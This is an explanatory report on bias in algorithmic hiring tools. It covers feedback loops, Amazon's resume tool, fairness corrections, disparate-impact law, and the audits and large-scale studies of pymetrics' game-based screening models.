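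Because the label also depended on whether applicants accepted their offers, the researchers trained new models to predict offers alone. The supervised version selected even fewer Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. They made up under 2% of its selections, compared with about 15% for the exploring version.

A second problem is that nobody has run these models live. When a model picked an applicant, the researchers could add the outcome to its training data only if recruiters had also interviewed that person. If the exploring model picked 50 theater majors and the company had interviewed five of them, the model learned from only those five, so it stayed uncertain about theater majors and kept giving them a bonus for longer. The Black and Hispanic share showed no sign of falling over the 16 months, which the researchers interpret as evidence that these applicants were doing well in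 interviews. Slow learning could also have kept the share up, so it might settle below 24% in a live model.

In simulations where the models received every outcome, the researchers gradually raised the quality of Black applicants. The exploring model detected the improvement much sooner than the supervised one, though the supervised one eventually caught up. When the researchers instead lowered the quality of applicants from a minority group, the exploring model selected far fewer of them. Exploration therefore gives a group's applicants a chance to show their quality, but does not guarantee them a share of the interviews.

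Exploration also has drawbacks. At this company, it led to an estimated five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the supervised model, although the gap had closed by the end of the period. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audits a tool that suggests the order in which academic hiring committees should read applications. The tool learns from a committee's verdicts on some of the resumes. In tests with 300 artificial resumes and simulated committees, a committee had to read 82% of the pile to find nearly all the relevant candidates when the tool selected the resumes it was least certain about for these verdicts, compared with 69% when it selected them at random. However, this tool discards its model after each session, so it never gains the long-term benefit that Li and colleagues sought. It also selected resumes for uncertainty alone, whereas Li and colleagues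 add their bonus to a prediction of quality, which avoids many hopeless cases.

There is also an ethical objection to choosing people at random. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) warn in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* that it can harm those chosen, for example by putting them in insecure jobs. This objection is stronger for experimental hiring than for experimental interviews, which take up an afternoon of an unsuccessful applicant's time. Each experimental interview also takes a place from another applicant.

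### How a model's choices become its training data

Once an employer uses a model, the model's choices determine which outcomes the employer will see next. Chien and colleagues describe this as a cycle of fitting a model, selecting people, and adding the results for those selected to the data. They call it censoring when the cycle never selects a certain type of person, so no result can correct the model.

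Errors in the records can lead a model to reject every applicant of a certain type. In one of their examples, 70% of these applicants would succeed, but the records wrongly list 40% of the successes as failures. The data then show a success rate of 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, so a model with a 50% cut-off rejects them all. If the employer later fixes its record-keeping, these applicants gain nothing, because none of them were hired and so none appear in the new records.

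A temporary change of policy can have the same effect. In another simulation, using a different cut-off for a single period shut out one group permanently, despite many later rounds of retraining. An employer that raised its pass mark during a recession could do the same by accident.

The usual accuracy tests do not reveal this. Chien and colleagues simulated a group that made up 15% of applicants and had no successful members in the initial data. The model never selected anyone from that group. On the data the system had collected, which left out the people the model was wrong about, its AUC was 0.81, slightly better than the 0.80 of a model with representative initial data. On a fair sample of all applicants, its AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.76 for the other model.

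This can happen without prejudice. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models companies that only want the best worker and share data on everyone they hire. Workers come from equally skilled groups, but the companies have to learn how to interpret each group's resumes and references separately. If they overrate a group by chance, they hire from it and discover the mistake, but if they underrate it, they stop hiring from it and never get the data that would correct them.

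Small groups are more exposed to this kind of bad luck. Suppose half of all workers in every group succeed. If a company has hired four people from a minority, there is a 31% chance that at most one of them succeeded, making the group's apparent success rate 25% or less. With 40 hires from the majority, the chance of a rate that low is about 0.1%. In Komiyama and Noda's model, the companies' average losses from bad choices fade over time if the groups are the same size, but persist if one group is smaller.

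Komiyama and Noda propose subsidizing hires from the group with too little data until companies know enough about it. They also examine the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority finalist for each job. The rule gives underrated applicants a way to show their ability, but it can take an interview away from a better majority applicant, so they prefer to use it only temporarily.

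*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) finds that feedback can perpetuate, strengthen or even reduce a bias, so retraining does not always make things worse. Much depends on whether the employer hires anyone the model would have rejected. If managers sometimes hire people with low scores, or one office doesn't use the model, the employer will see how some of those people perform.

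Models that compare a client's best employees with strangers, as pymetrics' did in 2020, could reinforce the errors of earlier models. If the first model rewards speed for no good reason, as in the earlier example, most of the client's employees will be quick after the client has used it for a few years. Speed will then distinguish them from the strangers even more clearly in the data used to train a second model. To find out whether speed matters for the job, the client would have to hire some slow people.

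## Does removing sex, race and their proxies remove the disparity?

Deleting sex and race from a model's features rarely removes a disparity, because other features carry the same information. Vendors therefore use stronger corrections, which can bring selection rates close together but usually make the model somewhat less accurate. Amazon tried the simplest kind of correction on an experimental resume tool in the 2010s, then abandoned the tool.

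### Amazon's resume tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on the accounts of five people who knew about the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built software to find promising candidates on the web and rate resumes from one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes. The training data were resumes sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

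By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the models rated men and women differently for technical jobs. The models marked down resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' resumes.

Amazon edited the models to ignore the offending terms, but they could still sort men from women in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of this bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results that were close to random.

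Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. It is therefore unknown whether the tool kept any woman from being hired.

The Reuters report also omits the label the models were trained to predict, so it is unclear why they penalized women. A shortage of women in the data does not by itself produce a penalty. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied and Amazon hired 10% of each. If 20 of the women had "women's" on their resumes, about two would have been hired, the same 10% rate. A model trained to predict who was hired would have no statistical basis for penalizing the word.

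The models would penalize the word "women's" if recruiters had hired women at a lower rate than men, in which case the models would have inherited the recruiters' prejudice. They would also penalize it if they learned to pick out people who resembled Amazon's past applicants from a group on the web with a more even mix of men and women, because the word would be rarer among the applicants. That would be a design mistake, and it could happen at a company with perfectly fair recruiters.

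### How weak proxies add up

Removing a few terms from resumes fails to hide an applicant's sex because a model can combine many weak clues. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers, and a certain phrase appears on 60% of women's resumes and 40% of men's. Guessing an applicant's sex from that phrase alone is right 60% of the time. If many other phrases are equally weak clues and independent of one another within each sex, guessing the sex that most of them indicate is right more often.

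| Number of weak proxies | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Each clue multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5 (60/40). If eight of eleven clues point to a woman and three to a man, the odds that the person is a woman are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is an 88% chance. Real clues overlap, so a model needs more of them, but Amazon's had 50,000 terms to use.

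If the label differs between men and women, any feature that separates them helps the model predict the label, even if nobody tells the model to look for sex. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of managers who rate men lower. The phrase "my husband" in a video interview can then help predict the ratings, simply because it suggests that the speaker is a woman.

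Data from games contains proxies too. Wilson and colleagues found no obvious ones, such as zip codes, in one pymetrics client's data. But 19 of the 64 game features differed significantly between men and women on one statistical test, and 30 did on another. Of the comparisons between pairs of racial groups, 18% to 33% showed a significant difference. With thousands of players, such tests detect even very small differences, though these can add up to a large one across many features.

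### Dropping the features that differ most

HireVue and pymetrics advertised this correction in 2019. Rottman and colleagues, who all worked at HireVue, measured the downside of making it. They used video interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one American organization, which had hired 13,518 of them and later rated their teaching. Human raters had scored the interviews at the time, so no algorithm had influenced who was hired.

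Transcripts of four answers per person yielded 16,285 features, most of which recorded whether the applicant had used a particular word. The researchers then repeated three steps:

1. Fit a weighted sum of the features to the performance ratings.
2. For each feature, divide its contribution to the gaps between groups by its contribution to the scores.
3. Delete the 100 features with the highest ratios.

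Black teachers' ratings averaged 0.44 standard deviations below white teachers'. In the first model's scores, the gap was 0.62. This widening is normal because scores vary less than the ratings they predict, so the same difference in rating points amounts to more standard deviations.

After 40 rounds the researchers had deleted 4,000 features, and the gap had fallen to 0.07. But the correlation between scores and ratings had dropped from 0.556 to 0.418, so the model explained 43% less of the variation in ratings. Some of the deleted words had carried information about teaching as well as race.

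Deleting features is also inefficient. The label still contains the gap, so each new model fits better if it reproduces the gap, which it does by putting more weight on the remaining proxies. One remaining feature's contribution to the gap grew by about a third as the researchers deleted the first 500 features.

The vendor uses data on race and sex to decide which features to delete, but the finished model applies the same formula to everyone and never receives either attribute. Rottman and colleagues conclude that this does not legally count as disparate treatment.

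### Penalizing the gap during training

Their second method keeps every feature and changes what the computer tries to minimize:

total cost = squared errors + α × squared weights + β × squared group gaps

The first two terms are the usual ones, which reward accuracy and discourage overfitting. The third is the squared difference between each group's average score and the overall average, added up across all groups. If β is zero, the model is an ordinary one. Raising β brings the groups' average scores closer together but allows more prediction error.

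The last two columns below convert the published gaps into impact ratios, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

| Model | Correlation with ratings | Black–white gap | Impact ratio if 50% of white applicants pass | Impact ratio if 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.556 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 2,000 features deleted | 0.468 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
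| 4,000 features deleted | 0.418 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.521 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Penalty, β = 10 | 0.488 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The penalty keeps much more of the accuracy than deleting 4,000 features does, for the same gap of 0.07. With β = 1, a client that passes half of its applicants could satisfy the four-fifths rule with a modest loss of accuracy, but a client that passes one in ten would need a stronger penalty.

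Deleting a feature is the same as setting its weight to zero. The penalized model can also do that if it is the best choice, but it can make finer adjustments too, or even reverse the weight's sign. One feature in the study slightly lowered applicants' scores in the ordinary model, which was based on the ratings alone, but raised them under a strong penalty, because a higher weight narrowed the gaps between groups.

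This makes the method harder to defend than simple deletion, because the model uses a proxy to compensate a group. Rottman and colleagues argue that it is lawful because nobody's race or sex enters the formula that scores them. When Raghavan and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no court case that had tested algorithmic corrections, and legal scholars disagreed about such corrections.

The results come from one employer, and the applicants' race, sex and age were inferred by software from their names and video stills. The software's reported accuracy for ethnicity was 87%, so the measured gap is probably smaller than the true one. The penalty also equalizes only the groups' average scores. If one group's scores are more spread out, pass rates can still differ when the pass mark is high.

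### Searching for a model that passes

A vendor can also build many models without changing the training method, then choose one with a good impact ratio. This works because equally accurate models can make different mistakes, which computer scientists call model multiplicity.

| | Men passed | Women passed | Errors | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 good, 20 weak | 30 good, 0 weak | 40 | 80% | 0.43 |
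| Model 2 | 40 good, 10 weak | 40 good, 10 weak | 40 | 80% | 1.00 |

A vendor that looked only at accuracy could pick either model. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out that developers already try many versions of a model to find the most accurate, so recording the disparity of each one adds little work. They suggest varying the features, the handling of missing data and the training settings. The less accurate the original model, the more room to redistribute its errors.

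The search that pymetrics ran in 2020, comparing sets of features on a reference group of past players, was of this type.

A long search will also turn up models that reach a ratio of 0.8 by luck. For example, 100 candidate models might each pass 50% of one racial group and 37.5% of another among real applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the vendor tests them on 2,000 people from each group, about four of the 100 will show a ratio of 0.8 or more by chance. A vendor that stops at the first model to reach 0.8 may well release one of those four. The vendor can guard against this by testing the chosen model again on people whose data played no part in the choice. pymetrics told its auditors that it kept testing models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed.

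### What the pymetrics audit tested

The Northeastern auditors took steps to protect their independence. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, which received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company and put the contract and budget online. They could publish unfavorable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. pymetrics supplied the code from seven completed client projects, with full data for one of them. The auditors set out to answer five questions.

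| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use sex or race as a feature? | No |
| Can a client get a biased model through by supplying manipulated employee data? | The auditors could not; the search either removed the bias or failed the model |
| Can a pymetrics employee release an untested model? | The software would not prevent it, but a second data scientist reviews each release |
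| Do the data-cleaning steps distort the test? | Not substantially |

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, but they had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of groups or the use of the four-fifths rule as the goal. They also didn't examine the games' link to job performance or the tests on real applicants, and they had to rely largely on the company's own data to judge whether the reference group resembled job seekers.

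The audit did not cover combinations of sex and race either, because the federal categories do not include them. Suppose a model passes 60% of white women and Black men, and 40% of white men and Black women, with equal numbers in each group. Men and women then pass at the same rate, 50%, and so do white and Black applicants, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1.0. Yet Black women pass only two-thirds as often as white women. pymetrics was interested in checking for this, but feared a legal dispute if it gave up accuracy to meet a standard that regulators did not recognize.

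The audit is good evidence that the software enforced the company's chosen standard on the reference group the company had assembled. The data that Bommasani and colleagues analyzed are a better guide to the effect on real applicants.

### Scoring within groups

The most direct way to equalize selection rates is to compare each applicant only with others from the same group. If an employer takes the top 10% of men and the top 10% of women, the impact ratio is always 1.0.

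The US Employment Service adjusted scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery by race and ethnicity, a practice known as race-norming. Average scores differed a good deal between ethnic groups, so the service reported each applicant's result as a percentile within one of three groups (Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else). Employers saw the same score for two people at the 80th percentile of their own groups, even if one had answered more questions correctly. In 1986 the Department of Justice challenged the practice as disparate treatment.

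According to Raghavan and colleagues, a National Academy of Sciences study then examined the policy and recommended keeping it, because without it minority applicants would face more "false rejections", in which the test turns away people who could do the job. This can happen even if the test predicts equally well for everybody. Suppose scores correlate at 0.3 with performance in both groups, and the minority averages one standard deviation lower on the test and so 0.3 standard deviations lower in performance. An employer that passes everyone above the majority's average score rejects about 40% of the majority's good workers (those who would perform above the majority's average) and about 77% of the minority's. Passing the top half of each group cuts the second figure to about 38%, but somewhat lowers average performance among those who pass.

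Congress did not follow the recommendation, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the practice. Rottman and colleagues advise against any method that adjusts scores or features separately for each group when selecting applicants in the United States.

The ban rules out scoring within groups, which may in theory be the most accurate way to equalize selection rates. That method keeps the applicants inside each group in the same order, whereas deleting a feature can change that order. Suppose a model adds an applicant's skills test result to their years of experience, and both predict performance. A woman with a test result of 6 and five years' experience scores 11, and another with a result of 7 and one year's experience scores 8. If women in the pool have less experience on average, a vendor might delete that feature, and the second woman would then score higher, by 7 to 6. The selection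 rates may now be equal, but the employer hires the weaker of the two women.

### Does a cheap correction create a duty to use it?

The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which banned race-norming, also wrote disparate impact into Title VII. Under it, a plaintiff can win by producing a less discriminatory alternative. Finding one was slow and expensive when employers used paper tests. Software has made the search almost trivial for models with many features, so Raghavan and colleagues see a legal risk in skipping it.

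Black and colleagues argue that companies should have a duty to search for equally accurate models with less disparity before they use a hiring model. A rejected applicant normally has to propose the alternative, but lacks the training data and the means to build one, while the developer has both. Black and colleagues also think it makes little sense to call a model "necessary" for the business if reasonable effort would have uncovered such an alternative.

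They find some support in older law. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and a federal appeals court soon held that an employer could prove necessity only if no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described the three-step procedure used today, in which the plaintiff presents the alternative, but it did not expressly reject the earlier approach. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 told employers to look for alternatives as part of a validity study. In June 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate impact cases much harder to win. Congress responded in 1991 by restoring the law on alternatives as it had stood the day before that ruling, but did not explain what that law was, which leaves room for argument. Their argument will lose some of this support if the EEOC withdraws the guidelines.

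*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule for the search, which skeptics say has no natural end because one more model might always be fairer. The developer states what it costs to train another model and what a given reduction in disparity is worth, then keeps retraining until the expected improvement from one more model is worth less than the cost. The method gives an upper limit on that improvement, which the developer could show to a court.

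In their tests on credit and housing data, about 60 models were enough. Each model after that improved the result by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models. But the rule covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a company could quickly reach the point where more runs add little and still have overlooked a better set of features.

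### Will the alternative work on new applicants?

A plaintiff who has the employer's data can always produce a model that looks better on that data. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove this in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* with a deliberately impractical rule that selects only those people in the training data who did well, plus everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the training data and produces no disparity among the later applicants, but it is useless for hiring because it accepts all of them.

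This rule differs only in degree from an ordinary model that has overfitted its data. Testing on held-back data would normally reveal the overfitting, but by the time a case reaches court both sides may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to consider how well a model can reasonably be expected to perform on new people. Courts should not prefer a plaintiff's huge neural network to an employer's simple regression merely because the network fits the existing records more closely.

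Suppose two models look identical during development, and the employer picks one at random. A year of applicants then shows that the other would have had less disparity. The employer did nothing wrong, but requiring it to switch might still be right. Laufer and colleagues prefer to judge past conduct on the data the company had at the time, but they see a case for using all the data, including later results, when deciding what should change in future.

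Accuracy and equal selection rates conflict only when a model is nearly perfect. If one group has a larger share of good workers, a perfectly accurate model does select more people from it. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another would do well. A perfect model could equalize the rates by also passing ten weaker people from the second group. It would then pass every good worker and 9% of the others. For any model less accurate than this, there is, at least in theory, an equally accurate alternative with no disparity. Real hiring models are far less accurate, so an employer can seldom defend a disparity by claiming that accuracy requires it. The calculation doesn't show how to find the alternative, though, because it assumes that somebody already knows who will do well.

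Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search by retraining models up to 100 times on random samples of the data, choosing the one with the least disparity and trying it on new people. On a dataset about income, the gap in selection rates was 1 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average model's. One type of model also became slightly more accurate, but another became less accurate. On a much smaller credit dataset, which had little disparity to begin with, the search didn't measurably reduce disparity. The chosen model was the least discriminatory of the 100 on new people only about 1% of the time, no more often than a model picked at random.

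Neither of these studies used hiring data. With 50 incumbents, a vendor could hardly tell whether two models are equally accurate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately. It tests statistically whether such an alternative exists, because regulators have only a finite sample.

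### Equal selection rates from a wrong label

All these methods take the label as given, but they may still undo some of its bias. In the earlier example of supervisors who underrated group B, the model gave all 50 places to group A. If the vendor forces equal selection rates, the model picks 25 good workers from each group. The correction works because the supervisors treated all of B's good workers alike.

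A model can pass men and women at equal rates and still be biased if supervisors judge one group by the wrong quality. Suppose they rate men on their work but women on how agreeable they are. Of 100 men and 100 women, half of each group are good at the job, and half of the women are agreeable, whether or not they are good at the job. A model trained on these ratings passes the 50 good men and the 50 agreeable women. The impact ratio is 1.0, and the scores match the ratings perfectly. But 25 of the women who pass are weak at the job, and 25 good women are rejected. Once hired, the women will do worse on average than the men, which may seem to confirm the prejudice that produced the ratings.

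Correcting the scores can also be a mistake. In the teaching study, the strongest penalty left Black teachers' actual ratings about 0.42 standard deviations below those of white teachers with the same score, compared with 0.13 before any correction. The corrected scores may be closer to the truth if the ratings were prejudiced, but if the ratings were accurate, the model now overestimates one group and underestimates another. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on why the ratings differ, which cannot be determined from the interview data.

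A broader search could vary the label, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict. Black and colleagues list how a company formulates its problem among the choices developers should vary. Changing the label could matter more than any amount of retraining. At the retailer Benson and colleagues studied, ratings of potential favored men, while ratings of performance favored women.

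## What have deployed models done to real applicants?

Across all the jobs it screened for, pymetrics recommended Black applicants about 90% as often as white ones. But at roughly one in ten of the positions that researchers could test, its models recommended Black applicants far less often than the most successful group. Bommasani and colleagues found this by analyzing 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Unlike the earlier code audit, which tested models on a reference group of past players, this study examined how the models scored real applicants.

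pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from a draft, but not change or block the findings.

### The results position by position

The researchers compared each racial group with whichever group the model recommended most often for the same position. They counted adverse impact only where the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race.

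| Group | Recommended overall | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications sent to the corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

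The correction is needed because, when researchers test hundreds of positions, some gaps will look significant by chance. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which requires stronger evidence and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. The uncorrected figures still matter legally, because a regulator investigating one employer might test only a few positions.

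The best-performing group at any position owes its lead partly to chance, so comparing other groups with it slightly exaggerates the gaps. But the same exaggeration would apply to white applicants, and they faced adverse impact at only four positions.

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions. If the models had recommended them as often as the most successful group, another 11,513 of those applications would have passed, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. Asian applicants sent 115,317 applications to positions with adverse impact against them, and another 29,320 would have passed at the most successful group's rate, a gap of about 25 points.

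The 25.9% figure is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, but many of those applications still passed. The shortfall in recommendations equals about 7% of all applications from Black applicants and just under 4% of those from Asian applicants.

After correction, adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions and 13.9% of business and finance positions, but only 3.1% of sales positions. The counts are small (8 of 48 computing positions, for example), and about half of the applications had no occupation code.

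Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, with only 17 positions showing it against women and one against men. When the researchers combined race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their own group. These figures are higher partly because each group is compared with the most successful combination of race and sex, which is a stricter test. They are still relevant to the 2020 audit, which did not test such combinations.

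### How pooling hides the gaps

In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary published by Stanford's AI institute, the researchers give the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Job | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Impact ratio |
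|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71, against white applicants |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60, against Black applicants |
| Both pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out when the vendor adds the jobs together.

Pooling can also hide a gap when both jobs disadvantage the same group. Suppose the warehouse passes 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, while the finance firm passes 40% and 28%, a ratio of 0.70. If 300 Black and 100 white people apply to the warehouse, and 100 Black and 300 white people apply to the finance firm, then 208 of 400 Black applicants pass overall (52%), compared with 200 of 400 white applicants (50%). Black applicants have the higher overall pass rate because more of them applied to the warehouse, where pass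 rates are higher for both groups.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that they found a pattern roughly like the warehouse and finance example. But only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so complete reversals seem to have been rare, and something else must have offset the gaps. Adding the 11,513 missing recommendations would raise the overall rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the white rate. So at the remaining positions, Black applicants either did a little better than white applicants on average or tended to apply where pass rates were higher. The published figures do not separate these explanations.

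Bommasani and colleagues argue that relying on a pooled figure is at best an incomplete reading of the federal guidelines, which apply to each job separately. The guidelines are meant to detect discrimination by a single employer, so an employer that rejects Black applicants cannot defend itself by citing another company's warehouse hiring.

### The vendor's own figures

pymetrics' staff had earlier analyzed the company's results and found no disparity that would prompt legal scrutiny. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, summarizes their figures, which covered about 400,000 candidates and 60 models built for 26 employers. The average impact ratio was 0.93 between Black and white candidates, 0.97 between Hispanic and white candidates, and 0.98 between women and men.

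The company calculated a ratio for each model but published only the averages and standard deviations. The ratios comparing Black and white candidates averaged 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, about one in ten would fall below 0.8. The independent researchers found adverse impact at 10.6% of positions. The match is partly luck, because the two studies define the gap somewhat differently, but their data conflict much less than their conclusions do.

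Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, did not respond to a request for comment. Harver's undated *Summary of Bias Audit Results* reports that an outside audit for New York City's hiring law found that the pymetrics assessments met the required standards. The data agreement gave pymetrics the right to start fixing any problems before publication and to have the paper describe those efforts, but the paper describes none.

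### Why models that passed the test failed later

If pymetrics followed its own rule, these models had all reached a ratio of at least 0.8 on the reference group. The most likely reason for the later failures is that applicants for a particular job differ from that group. Suppose a model passes fast players, and half of both the Black and the white players in the reference group are fast, so the ratio is 1.0. A bank then uses the model after recruiting at universities where quick test-takers are common and most students are white. If 65% of its white applicants and 50% of its Black applicants are fast, the ratio falls to 0.77.

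The 1,746 positions shared 555 models, so one model could serve several positions with different kinds of applicants. Some models may also have passed the original test by luck. The new results do not show how long a failing model stayed in use before pymetrics replaced it.

Bana guesses that the games separate racial groups because behavior in them acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pump up balloons that may pop, and she told Smith that caution may look very different in someone at the poverty line than in someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the employees clients used to train their models were not very diverse. The researchers had no data on those employees and present no causal evidence.

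The two suspicions are compatible, because a difference in how groups play affects the scores only if the model gives weight to that behavior, and that weight depends on which employees the client chose. If unrepresentative employees were a major cause, the gaps should be widest at the positions where those employees were least diverse. pymetrics could check this if it kept a record of those employees' race, but nobody has published such a test.

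### What the missing data could change

Only 40% of applicants in the data reported their race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers expect that they undercounted the harm, because they could not test many positions or count affected applicants whose race they did not know. They are probably right about the number of people, but the percentages could be too high or too low, depending on who chose to answer.

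Small samples also make real gaps hard to detect. If a position has 100 white applicants, of whom 58 pass, and 20 Black applicants, the gap is statistically significant only if six or fewer of the Black applicants pass. Their pass rate would then be about 0.5 times the white rate. A true ratio of 0.75 would usually go undetected, especially after the correction for multiple tests.

Many of the jobs may also fall outside US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country (more than half gave none), and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is still a useful benchmark for these jobs, but a ratio below 0.8 has no special legal status in London.

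Even in the United States, adverse impact alone does not settle a legal case. The researchers could not assess whether the models were valid, because they did not know how well any applicant would have done the job or how closely the scores matched what employers wanted. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with less adverse impact.

The researchers note that an experiment with fictitious resumes found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions, which looks similar to their 10.6%. The experimenters made the resumes equally appealing, so they could attribute the gap to the names. The pymetrics gap, however, could include real differences between applicants as well as errors in the model.

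An employer could learn more by advancing a random sample of applicants regardless of their model scores and seeing how they do, as Bana recommends. This would also reduce the selective labels problem, in which the employer has performance data only for the people it hired.

### Rejected everywhere

Applicants who failed one employer's pymetrics screening often did not get a fresh start at the next employer that used it, because pymetrics reused game results and sometimes whole models. The researchers found 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model, but very few people had applied to both employers in a pair.

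More often, different models assessed applicants but rewarded similar styles of play. About 534,000 people applied to more than one position. Among the 35,712 who applied to exactly four, 10% received no recommendations. Among the 522 who applied to ten, 4%, or only about 21 people, received none.

To judge whether these rates are high, the researchers calculated what would happen if each decision were independent. They imagined sending a different random applicant to each position, so that one person's failure at the first job revealed nothing about the next. If three positions reject 40%, 50% and 30% of applicants, the chance that all three reject is

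0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%

The average rejection rate for a pymetrics position was about 42%. If every position had that rate and rejections were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.42⁴), and about 0.02% of people who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on the actual rejection rate at each position. The observed share of applicants rejected from every position they applied to was above that baseline for every number of applications examined.

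Moderate differences between people are enough to produce such a result. Suppose half of all applicants face a 66% chance of rejection at every position, and the other half an 18% chance. The average is still 42%, but the share rejected four times out of four rises from 3% to nearly 10%:

½ × 0.66⁴ + ½ × 0.18⁴ ≈ 0.095

It is hard to tell why some people face worse odds everywhere. They may play the games in a way that the models wrongly penalize, or they may be weaker candidates for most of these jobs.

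### The comparison with fictitious resumes

Bommasani and colleagues used the same resume experiment for a comparison not tied to a single vendor. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters had sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies and recorded which applications led to a call or message from the employer. Bommasani and colleagues treated resumes with the same name and personal characteristics as one applicant, then counted how often that applicant heard from no employer.

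| Applications per fictitious applicant | Number of such applicants | Expected to hear from nobody | Actually heard from nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The results were close to what independent decisions would produce, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the extra repeated rejections at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

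The experiment cannot support much of that conclusion. Kline, Rose and Walters designed their resumes to be equally appealing, so no fictitious applicant was weak enough that every employer would have good reason to reject them. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers with separate methods would often reject the same people. A fair comparison would follow real applicants through several companies that screen independently. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say whether people rejected by every model would have done the jobs well, because they have no measure of applicants' quality.

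The finding matters even if the scores are poor. A good applicant will probably get past at least one of ten employers that make different mistakes, but may be rejected by all ten if they buy scores with the same errors.

### Could applicants escape by applying more widely?

Software produces the same output for the same input, so the researchers could find out how applicants would have scored for jobs they never applied for. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 of its models. Because the company's systems had changed, only 939 of the applicants had usable results.

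Every person in the sample was recommended by at least 52 models, about 11% of them, so no one was shut out of the whole system. Someone with an 11% chance at each job could still easily believe they had been. If that person applied to 25 positions with randomly chosen models, they would have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendations.

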